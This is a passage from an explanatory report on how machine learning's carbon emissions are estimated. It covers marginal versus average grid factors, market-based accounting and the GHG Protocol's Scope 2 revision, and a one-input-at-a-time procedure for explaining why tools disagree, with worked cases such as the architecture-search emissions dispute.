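| How would emissions change if the job ran at another time or place? | Short-run marginal |
| How would emissions change if this demand continued for years? | Long-run marginal |
| What emissions go with the electricity this company contracted to buy? | Contract-based |

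### The same training jobs in different places and at different times

Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) were among the first to test how much machine learning's carbon emissions depend on where and when it runs. In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, they recorded the graphics-card energy use of 11 training jobs, then calculated what each job would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's cloud. They used marginal emissions rates estimated by the organisation WattTime for every five minutes of 2020.

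Training the language model BERT for 36 hours on eight V100 cards used 37.3 kWh. The same electricity would have emitted about 7 kg of CO2 in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest, or roughly 190 and 700 grams per kilowatt-hour. The time of day mattered less. A six-hour job in the central United States emitted up to 8% more if it started at midnight instead of 6 a.m.

The researchers also tested two ways of avoiding hours with high emissions, averaging the savings over all regions:

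- **Delaying the start by up to 24 hours** saved about 26% for jobs of less than half an hour, but only 0.5% for an eight-day job, which runs through clean and dirty hours whenever it starts.
- **Pausing and resuming** saved 11.4% for the eight-day job if it could take twice as long.

These savings are upper limits, because the calculation used historical data and so assumed perfect knowledge of future carbon rates.

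The range between Dodge and colleagues' regions is less than fourfold, far below the 37-fold range between US states in CodeCarbon's data. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) cites a difference of up to 30 times between grids. Dodge and colleagues looked at different places, but their use of marginal rates probably also narrowed the range, since fossil-fuel plants often meet extra demand even on a grid with low average carbon intensity.

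Later work supports that explanation. Vergallo, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of the 'Follow-the-Sun' Strategy in Mitigating the Carbon Footprint*, repeated the test with four fraud-detection models, seven European cities and WattTime's marginal rates for 2021:

| Strategy | Average saving |
|---|---|
| Delay the start by up to 24 hours | 5.7% |
| Pause and resume, taking up to 24 hours longer | 6.5% |
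| Start at once and move to the cleanest city | 5.9% |
| Delay the start and move between cities | 14.6% |

Moving the workload between cities without delaying it cut emissions by only 5.9%, although the seven cities included Paris, where the average emission factor is very low. This suggests that the cities' marginal emission rates were similar. The calculation assumed that a machine was available in every city and that pausing used no energy.

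Savings can be much larger when a job follows surplus renewable power. Grid operators sometimes curtail wind and solar plants, ordering them to reduce their output because the grid can't use all of it. In *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (2026), training a language model took 36.0 to 37.7 kWh in every scenario, but emissions were 11.4 to 27.1 kg when the job stayed in one region and 1.38 kg when it moved between sites to use curtailed power. These figures also use WattTime's marginal rates, which fall towards zero during curtailment. An average factor would probably show a smaller saving because other plants are still burning fuel at those times.

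*CATS* (2026) simulated jobs in four regions and found that moving them between regions cut emissions by 27.5%, while delaying them within a region cut emissions by about 2%. These percentages are more useful than the absolute figures, which can't be right. For one group of graphics cards, the results list 155 pounds of carbon for 894 megawatt-hours, or less than a tenth of a gram per kilowatt-hour.

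### The dispute over marginal factors

Dodge and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft, argue that people deciding where and when to run a job should use marginal factors, because only these estimate the effect of the decision. WattTime takes the same position. Shi and Yan cite a simulation of data-centre scheduling in which moving jobs according to marginal factors was the only strategy that reduced the grid's total emissions. Moving them according to average factors left the total almost unchanged or slightly higher.

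The same simulation shows why marginal factors don't work for dividing a grid's emissions among its users. When the researchers used the marginal rate to calculate every user's emissions, the total was more than twice what the power plants had emitted.

Wiesner and Kao, at the Technical University of Berlin, reject marginal factors for scheduling too, partly because nobody can observe which power plant responds to a particular job. The factor therefore always comes from a model that outsiders can't check. WattTime itself acknowledges that marginal emissions are "not directly measurable". Electricity Maps stopped providing marginal factors for this reason, although it accepts that they may be useful in future outside companies' electricity accounts. Both organisations supply the kind of data they defend, so neither is neutral.

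Wiesner and Kao also object that users can't tell from a marginal factor how much extra demand the grid can take before a different plant has to respond. Shi and Yan's results support this for very large loads. In one hour, the marginal plant was a coal plant emitting 960 grams per kilowatt-hour, but it had only 47.5 megawatts to spare. A gas plant emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour supplied the rest of a 100-megawatt increase, so the increase caused average emissions of about 660 grams per kilowatt-hour. For a 100-megawatt increase, the marginal factor was wrong by more than 10% in 15% to 21% of hours, depending on the month. For a one-gigawatt increase, it was wrong by that much in 60% to 83% of hours in every month except July.

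A single training run on a few servers is too small for that error to matter, but rapid changes in the marginal plant are a bigger problem. PJM publishes a marginal rate every five minutes, and Shi and Yan sorted these rates into four bands, including one typical of gas and one typical of coal. At a site in Virginia, the next rate was in the same band less than half the time, so a researcher who starts a six-hour job because the current rate is low can't expect the rate to stay low.

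Average factors are easier to plan with. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared two days one week apart and found that the average factor followed similar patterns on both, while the marginal factor followed very different ones. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) rejected marginal factors as too uncertain and noted that Google's scheduling system used averages. Google now uses hourly forecasts from Electricity Maps to schedule flexible computing, according to Electricity Maps' *Google data centers shift their computations to cleaner times and locations*.

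Wiesner and Kao propose replacing marginal factors with direct reports of available surplus power, which some grid operators, such as California's, already publish. *Ichnos+* (2026), a tool for scientific computing, instead advises users to choose the factor with the most detail in time and place, whether average or marginal. Two reports that follow this advice could be impossible to compare, because one might use an average factor and the other a marginal one.

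### The local grid or purchased clean power

Many technology companies pay for wind and solar power to offset their electricity use in their carbon accounts. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards most companies use to report emissions, has required two figures for electricity since 2015. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, often documented by certificates that a generator sells for each megawatt-hour of clean power. With the two Google factors from the previous section, a 100 kWh job has a location-based figure of 34.5 kg and a market-based figure of 9.4 kg.

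Dodge and colleagues argue that clean-energy contracts shouldn't influence where or when a job runs, because "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy". The international IFRS accounting rules require only the location-based figure, which uses the local grid's emissions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends also reporting the market-based figure, which counts those contracts, because customers who see only the location-based figure can't tell which supplier buys clean power.

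Contracts can also lead to double counting. Suppose a grid supplies 100 kWh of wind power and 100 kWh of gas power at 400 grams per kWh, so it emits 40 kg. Company A uses 100 kWh, buys certificates for all the wind power and reports zero. Company B uses the other 100 kWh, applies the grid average of 200 grams per kWh and reports 20 kg. Together they report only half of the grid's emissions, because both have counted the wind power. Company B should use the "residual mix", the electricity left after subtracting what others have claimed. Here the residual mix is all gas, so Company B would report 40 kg.

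Carbon figures also depend on how closely certificates must match the time and place of consumption. Under the current rules, a company can match electricity it uses at night in California with certificates for solar power generated by day in Texas, as long as both fall in the same year. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* proposed that large companies match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, using power that the grid could plausibly deliver to them. ("Scope 2" covers emissions from purchased energy.) Suppose a 100 kWh job runs evenly through the day and night, and its owner buys 100 kWh of solar certificates. Under annual matching, the job's reported emissions are zero. If hourly matching lets the certificates cover only half of the job, and the other 50 kWh is counted at a residual mix of 400 grams per kWh, the reported emissions are 20 kg.

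### Changes to the Greenhouse Gas Protocol

Supporters of hourly matching argue that it would encourage companies to pay for storage and for clean power when it is scarce. European grid operators support hourly matching, according to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*. Google already tracks its clean-energy purchases by the hour (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

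Opponents expect the rule to raise costs and reduce voluntary purchases of clean power. They include Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric, according to the news article *Apple Amazon Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol that tougher Scope 2 reporting*. Schneider Electric argues that the rule would discourage companies from pooling demand across a wide area to support a new wind or solar project.

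The consultation ended in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes support for hourly matching as low overall, but higher among data providers and organisations that run emissions-reporting programmes. OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 70% of the 909 respondents who answered the question gave hourly matching little or no support. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of all respondents, so the result mainly reflects the views of those who would have to apply the rule or advise on it.

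The proposal would also change the location-based figure. Companies would have to use the most precise factor that is free, public and credible. They would have to put precision of place before precision of time, so they would choose an annual factor for the local grid over an hourly factor for the whole country. They would also have to choose factors for electricity consumed in an area over factors for electricity generated there.

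None of this is final, because in July 2026 the board in charge of the standards asked for more work on several market-based approaches instead of adopting the hourly rule. The Protocol is also merging its company standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It now plans a new consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard for the fourth quarter of 2028, about a year later than it first expected (GHG Protocol, 2026). It is also developing a format in which companies would report their physical operations' emissions, their contract-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another.

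## How can a reader tell which assumption drives a disagreement?

Two published figures for the same workload usually differ in several of their assumptions, and the effects of some of these differences may cancel out. A reader who knows the tools' inputs can find which assumption matters most by changing one at a time.

### The procedure

1. **Match the workload and the boundary.** Check that both figures cover the same runs and the same equipment. If only one includes cooling or failed runs, add or remove them, or list them as a difference to test.
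2. **Separate energy from carbon.** Divide each tool's emissions by its energy to recover its carbon factor.
3. **List every input.** These are usually the running time, the power of each component, the utilisation, the PUE and the carbon factor.
4. **Replace one input at a time.** Start from one tool's calculation, put in the other tool's value for a single input, and note how far the result moves. Restore the original value before testing the next input.
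5. **Compare each change with the decision.** Work out how far the result would have to move before someone would choose differently.

The largest disagreement between tools doesn't always affect a decision. Suppose Bannour and colleagues had wanted to know whether training their larger model on French Press would emit less on the laboratory server or at the shared facility. Carbontracker reported 1.48 times as much energy on the server as at the facility, and ML CO2 Impact reported 1.15 times as much. Both machines were in France, so a carbon factor that is ten times too high multiplies both emissions figures by ten and can't change which is lower.

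A difference in PUE between the two places could change their order, because neither tool accounted for one. If the facility's PUE was 1.4 and the laboratory's 1.2, the facility's energy would rise by 17% relative to the laboratory's. That would reverse the order in ML CO2 Impact's results but not in Carbontracker's.

### Dividing a gap among multiplied factors

Suppose one tool assumes twice as much power as another and a carbon factor four times as high. Its emissions figure is then eight times as high. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so they can divide the gap between the two assumptions:

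**share of a factor = ln(ratio of that factor) ÷ ln(ratio of the results)**

Power accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 8, or one third, of the gap, and the carbon factor accounts for ln 4 ÷ ln 8, or two thirds. The shares add up to 100% and don't depend on the order in which the reader changes the factors.

The facility run lasted 118 minutes and 4 seconds, or 1.968 hours. ML CO2 Impact gave 0.59 kWh, which is 300 watts multiplied by 1.968 hours. The 300 watts is the TDP of the V100 version the researchers selected because the calculator didn't list the facility's own 250-watt version.

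Green Algorithms gave 1.03 kWh. It also counts memory, at 0.3725 watts per gigabyte, and the researchers list 32 gigabytes for this run, which adds 11.9 watts. With its default PUE of 1.67, the calculation is:

**(300 + 11.9) W × 1.968 h × 1.67 ≈ 1.025 kWh**

This matches the published figure to within rounding. The table compares the two reconstructed calculations:

| Input or result | ML CO2 Impact | Green Algorithms | Ratio | Log of ratio |
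|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1.968 h | 1.968 h | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Power counted | 300 W | 311.9 W | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| PUE | 1 (none) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.51 |
| **Energy** | 0.590 kWh | 1.025 kWh | 1.74 | 0.55 |
| Carbon factor | 432 g/kWh | 254 g/kWh | 0.59 | −0.53 |
| **Emissions** | 255 g | 260 g | 1.02 | 0.02 |

PUE accounts for 93% of the energy gap and memory for the other 7%, so someone reconciling these two energy figures should find out the facility's real PUE before checking memory.

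The published emissions figures nearly agree, at 250 and 260 grams, because Green Algorithms' lower carbon factor offsets its higher energy figure. Both are far too high for France. At the more realistic 39 grams per kilowatt-hour used earlier, the same energy figures give 23 and 40 grams, so the wrong carbon factors alone make the published figures about 11 and 6.5 times too high. A reader who saw only the emissions might take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

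Shares become useless when the results nearly agree, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Here PUE would account for about 2,500% of the emissions gap and the carbon factor for about −2,600%. The logarithms in the last column are easier to interpret because they show two large effects in opposite directions.

The procedure can also show that the relative gap between two tools is larger than it looks. For the same run, Carbontracker reported 0.548 kWh and Experiment Impact Tracker 0.865 kWh, a ratio of 1.58. Bannour and colleagues list a default PUE of 1.67 for Carbontracker and 1.58 for Experiment Impact Tracker. If the published figures include those defaults, removing them leaves 0.328 and 0.547 kWh for the machine itself, or an average of 167 and 278 watts, and raises the ratio to 1.67. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the card, processor and memory, so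 a reader can't trace the cause any further.

### Why added terms need a different treatment

Logarithmic shares don't work for components that a tool adds together. For example, ML CO2 Impact counts 0 watts for memory and Green Algorithms counts 11.9 watts, so the logarithm of the ratio between them is undefined.

Even when a ratio exists, it depends on the order of the changes. In the invented desktop example from the first section, the calculator assumed 300 watts for the card alone. The tracker counted 220 watts for the card and 60 for the processor and memory. Correcting the card's power first multiplies the total by 0.73 (from 300 to 220 watts). Correcting it after adding the processor and memory multiplies the total by 0.78 (from 360 to 280 watts).

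The card correction subtracts 80 W and the missing components add 60 W, whichever is applied first. A reader can therefore compare added terms in watts, then treat their sum as one factor alongside PUE and the carbon factor, as the table above does with "power counted".

The difference in kilowatt-hours attributed to each factor depends on the order in which the factors are changed. Adding memory to ML CO2 Impact's calculation raises the energy estimate by 0.023 kWh before the PUE adjustment and by 0.039 kWh after it.

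### The dispute over an architecture search

The best-known disagreement about machine learning's emissions concerns a neural architecture search, in which software tries thousands of network designs to find a better one. David So and colleagues at Google ran the search to improve the Transformer, a network design for language tasks, and published the result in 2019 as the Evolved Transformer.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated what the search would have emitted on ordinary graphics cards in an average American data centre. They assumed a server with eight NVIDIA P100 cards that drew 1,515 watts for 274,120 hours. With a PUE of 1.58 and 0.954 pounds of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour, their estimate comes to 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

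Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculated 3.2 tonnes for the search as Google ran it, 88 times less. The table divides that ratio among its causes:

| Cause | Strubell and colleagues | Patterson and colleagues | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32,768 | 4,096 | 8.0 | 46% |
| Size of the network | Transformer (Big) | Transformer (Base) | 2.3 | 19% |
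| Hardware | P100 cards | Google's TPU v2 chips | 3.3 | 27% |
| PUE | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 | 8% |
| Carbon factor | 433 g/kWh | 431 g/kWh | 1.0 | 0% |
| **Emissions** | 284 t | 3.2 t | 88 | 100% |

Batch size and network size describe the workload. Google's researchers had saved money by testing candidate designs on a small version of the task, but Strubell and colleagues assumed full-size training, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high. That error accounts for about 65% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Patterson and colleagues, who include the researchers behind the original search, accept that the necessary details were scattered through the 2019 paper describing it.

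The remaining factor of 4.7 comes from the difference between an average data centre using ordinary graphics cards and an efficient one using special-purpose chips. It isn't an error, because Strubell and colleagues weren't trying to estimate Google's own emissions.

The carbon factor hardly contributed because the grid in Georgia, where Google ran the search, was close to the American average. Patterson and colleagues convert Strubell and colleagues' factor of 0.954 pounds to 423 grams, but the correct conversion is 433 grams, and only that value reproduces the ratio of 88. A different method of carbon accounting would have mattered far more. Patterson and colleagues estimate that the same search would emit 0.6 tonnes at Google's site in Iowa, after deducting the clean power that Google buys there hour by hour.

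Strubell and colleagues' table contained a clue to the mistake. It listed the search both as 274,120 hours on eight P100 graphics cards and as 32,623 hours on a single TPU v2, with no emissions figure for the TPU because Google hadn't published its power draw. The P100 row comes to 2.19 million card-hours, 67 times the TPU hours, but Patterson and colleagues measured a TPU v2 as only 4.3 to 5.2 times as fast as a P100 on two Transformer models. Combining the TPU hours with the 208 watts that Google later measured, and keeping the average PUE and carbon factor, gives 4.6 tonnes.

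The ratio of 88 also contains two errors that partly cancel. Strubell and colleagues' server drew 189 watts per card, but Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts per P100, including fans, power supplies and a network switch. At 271 watts, the estimate for an average organisation would be about 13 times too high instead of 18.7. The hardware factor would rise from 3.3 to 4.7, because both sides would then count the same equipment. Outsiders can check the description of the workload against the 2019 paper, but they have to trust Google's power measurements.

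Other people then confused the search with training a single model. Strubell and colleagues had listed the two separately, with 192 pounds of CO2 equivalent for training the Transformer once and 626,155 for the search. According to Patterson and colleagues, the popular press presented the larger number as the emissions from training one model. A search can also serve many later models, as when Google used the Evolved Transformer for its chatbot Meena.

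Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) later wrote in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that outside estimates had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000. Dividing the 284 tonnes by 0.0024 tonnes, the 2021 figure for training the finished network once in Iowa, gives roughly the upper end of that range. If that is its source, most of the factor comes from comparing a search with a single training run. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell (2025), describe how best-effort estimates become misinformation when they lose their context.

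### Changing several inputs together

Replacing one input at a time is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, which studies how a result responds to its inputs. It can miss cases where two inputs strengthen each other's effects. A global sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs together, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations, with each input drawn from its own range.

*GreenPassport*, Lu's proposal for chatbot carbon accounts, includes an example where this matters. A customer in the central United States can use a local data centre, at 0.122 grams of CO2-equivalent per request, or a hypothetical site in western China with clean electricity. For the Chinese site, the calculation is:

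**0.24 Wh × 1.2 (PUE) × 50 g/kWh ÷ 1,000 + 0.00038 g for the network ≈ 0.0148 g**

The table shows the result of changing one input at a time across the ranges that Lu chose:

| Input | Range | Emissions per request |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.10 to 1.50 | 0.014 to 0.018 g |
| Carbon factor at the site | 5 to 150 g/kWh | 0.002 to 0.044 g |
| Network energy | 0.006 to 0.60 kWh per gigabyte | 0.014 to 0.018 g |
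| Size of the prompt | 10 kilobytes to 1 megabyte | 0.015 to 0.046 g |

None of these changes brings the Chinese site near the local 0.122 grams. But a large prompt sent over an energy-intensive network raises its total to 0.33 grams, well above the roughly 0.125 grams the local service would emit for the same prompt. The calculation multiplies prompt size by the network's energy intensity, so their combined effect is about nine times the sum of their separate effects.

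Lu's global analysis used 50,000 combinations of input values and also varied other inputs, including answer length and the local carbon factor. The Chinese site had clearly lower emissions than the local one in 42.5% of the combinations and higher emissions in 12.4%. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in the other 45.1%. The single estimate, which puts the Chinese site 88% below the local one, makes the difference look much clearer than these results do.

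These percentages depend on the ranges, which Lu chose as stress tests, and on how often each value appears in the sample, so they aren't probabilities. For example, allowing carbon factors above 150 grams at the Chinese site would make that site look worse.

Lu also removed parts of the calculation one at a time. Leaving out the network lowered the total by only 0.25% for a short request but by 66% for one that included long documents, so an input that is safe to ignore for one workload can account for most of the total for another.

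### Does a steady underestimate leave rankings intact?

Researchers often accept that a tracker reads low because they expect the error to affect every model in the comparison equally. For example, in *The Right Information Extraction Pipeline Depends on the Document*, Walser, Fadel Argerich and Fürst (2026) compared small AI models that pull facts such as names and dates out of documents. They cite Fischer's finding that CodeCarbon reads 20% to 30% low and argue that their comparisons "remain robust" because the shortfall is consistent.

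The argument holds if the tool always misses the same percentage. If CodeCarbon reports 75% of every model's energy, the models' order and the ratios between them are still correct. But a shortfall that varies between 20% and 30% can reverse a close comparison. Suppose model A uses 100 watt-hours, of which the tool reports 80%, and model B uses 110, of which it reports 70%. The tool then shows 80 for A and 77 for B. Such a reversal is possible whenever the true figures differ by less than about 14%, since 0.8 ÷ 0.7 is 1.14.

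A tracker may also miss a fixed number of watts, so it leaves out more energy the longer a run lasts. This is why CodeCarbon showed almost no difference between the slowest and fastest runs in Bouza Heguerte and colleagues' batch-size test. The error can also put two models in the wrong order if the one with the lower reading takes longer to run.

Most of Walser and colleagues' main results are large enough to hold despite such errors. Processing many requests together cut the energy per page by 38% to 85%. On contracts, a text-only model used 5.0 milliwatt-hours per page, while a similar-sized model that reads page images used 8.1.

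The researchers left the idle graphics card out of the energy figure for Tesseract, a program that turns page images into text on the processor, but counted the card for DeepSeek-OCR 2, a neural network that does the same job. For 500 contracts, they reported 12.9 watt-hours for Tesseract and 220.5 for DeepSeek-OCR 2. Tesseract's figure includes a constant 20 watts that CodeCarbon assumed for memory, so the program can't have run for more than 39 minutes. If the card had drawn its full rated 72 watts for that long, Tesseract's total would have been at most 59 watt-hours, and the neural network would still have used almost four times as much.

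When two totals are closer, leaving out the idle graphics card's energy can change which is lower. On scanned forms, a text-only model with Tesseract used 11.5 milliwatt-hours per page, and the image-reading model used 12.2. If the processor and memory drew 40 watts together (an invented figure), Tesseract took about seven minutes to read the forms. Counting the energy of a card that drew just over 5 watts while idle during that time would then reverse the order. Someone who already owns the machine should include the card's energy, but someone who could run Tesseract on a computer without a card should not.

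Random variation can be as large as these gaps. Walser and colleagues found that two of their single runs were 13% to 17% below the average of three repeats. They had repeated these measurements to test a less precise number format. The format saved 9% for that model, which a single run of each version couldn't have shown reliably.

Errors are least likely to cancel when the hardware differs. Patterson and colleagues report that Google's TPU v3 did twice as much work per watt as NVIDIA's V100 in measurements on large language models. Google measured the TPU v3 and OpenAI measured the V100. Based on the chips' published speed and thermal design power (TDP), the V100 should do 1.5 times as much work per watt as the TPU v3. But TDP overstated the power of the TPU systems by 45% to 84% and understated that of the V100 system by 9%. The V100 also ran at about a fifth of its maximum speed.

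Patterson and colleagues also compared two calculators with their own results. ML CO2 Impact's emissions estimates ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times those results, with an average ratio of 0.92. Despite an average close to 1, a tool with that range can rank two models in the wrong order even if one emits three times as much as the other. Green Algorithms' ratios ranged from 0.91 to 2.42.

Comparisons between different kinds of task can also be misleading. Rodriguez and colleagues tested a method that estimates energy use from the number of operations. Its estimates were well below those of the other methods only for image models, so it would make image models look too efficient beside a language model.

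The average size of a tool's errors says little about how well it ranks models. Lu tested several ways of predicting the graphics-card energy of a chatbot answer against published measurements:

| Method | Median error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lu's formula | 23.0% | 0.934 |
| EcoLogits | 52.6% | 0.964 |
| Estimate from the type of card alone | 56.5% | 0.596 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order is exactly right. EcoLogits had more than twice the median error of Lu's formula but ranked the cases slightly better. The estimate based on card type had almost the same median error as EcoLogits but ranked the cases much worse.

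### Which assumptions matter for which decision

| Decision | Check first | Usually cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models on one machine | Whether the tool reads or assumes power; equipment it leaves out, if running times differ; variation between repeats | PUE, carbon factor, the card's constant sensor error |
| Choosing between two sites | Carbon factors of the same kind for both sites; each site's PUE; speed and power of the hardware | Number of repeated runs, if it is the same at both sites |
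| Reporting a total | Which runs and equipment the figure includes; idle time; PUE; carbon factor | Nothing |
| Measuring a job that lasts seconds | How often the sensor updates; whether it has an energy counter; rounding; number of repeats | PUE and carbon factor, if the jobs run in the same place |

A reader choosing between two sites can often stop after checking the carbon factor. If one grid emits ten times as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as the other, no plausible difference in PUE will change which site emits less. If the carbon factors differ by only 20%, a PUE of 1.1 at one site and 1.5 at the other could change the result.

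### What to record

A reader can follow the procedure only if the original researchers published their inputs, and few do. For *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (2022), Hershcovich, Webersinke and colleagues read a random sample of 100 papers from a leading 2021 language-processing conference. Of these, 28 gave a running time for training or tuning, three gave a location, and none reported energy or emissions.

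They propose a "climate performance model card" with eleven items. The shorter version asks five questions:

- Is the model publicly available?
- How long did the final training run take?
- How long did all the experiments take?
- What was the power of the graphics card and processor?
- Where did the computing take place?

The longer version adds the carbon factor; the emissions from the final run, from all experiments, and from a single use of the model; any expected environmental benefits; and comments.

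The card would have exposed the wrong carbon factors in the six-tool comparison, because a reader could have seen 432 grams next to "France". It would not have explained the energy gap between the two calculators, because it doesn't include PUE. It also allows TDP as the power figure, on the grounds that a rough estimate is better than none. Two teams could fill in the card correctly for the same job and still report different emissions if one used TDP and the other used a tracker.

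Whether an estimate covers all the experiments or only the final training run matters at least as much as the power figure. Strubell and colleagues estimated 39 pounds of CO2 for training one of their own language models once, but 78,468 pounds for the whole project, which took 4,789 training jobs over about six months. In a checklist for climate and weather researchers, Dainelli and colleagues advise tracking every experiment from the start because the total is hard to reconstruct afterwards. They cite an estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. At two smaller developers, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%.

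The cases in this section and earlier ones suggest a fuller record:

- **Workload:** the runs included, their length, and any failed or trial runs left out
- **Hardware:** the exact model and number of chips, including the version of the card
- **Tool:** its name, version and mode, and whether it measured or estimated each component
- **Energy:** a figure for each component before PUE, and whether it is total or dynamic
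- **PUE:** the value and where it came from
- **Carbon factor:** the value, area, period and kind
- **Repeats:** the number of measurements and how much they varied

With this record, a later reader could replace any input, for example when a better carbon factor becomes available. Emissions alone don't allow that.

Existing rules and proposals settle only some of these choices. Hershcovich and colleagues noted in 2022 that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol had no part specific to computing. Its rules on purchased electricity cover the carbon factor, but not how to measure a chip's power or divide a shared server. Lu's format for chatbot requests goes further. It labels each input as measured, disclosed, estimated or missing, rejects entries that lack required information, and requires a stated rule for dividing the energy of shared machines. But each provider can choose its own rule, and the format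 leaves out training and hardware manufacturing. Two complete records could still give different figures for the same request, although a reader could see why.
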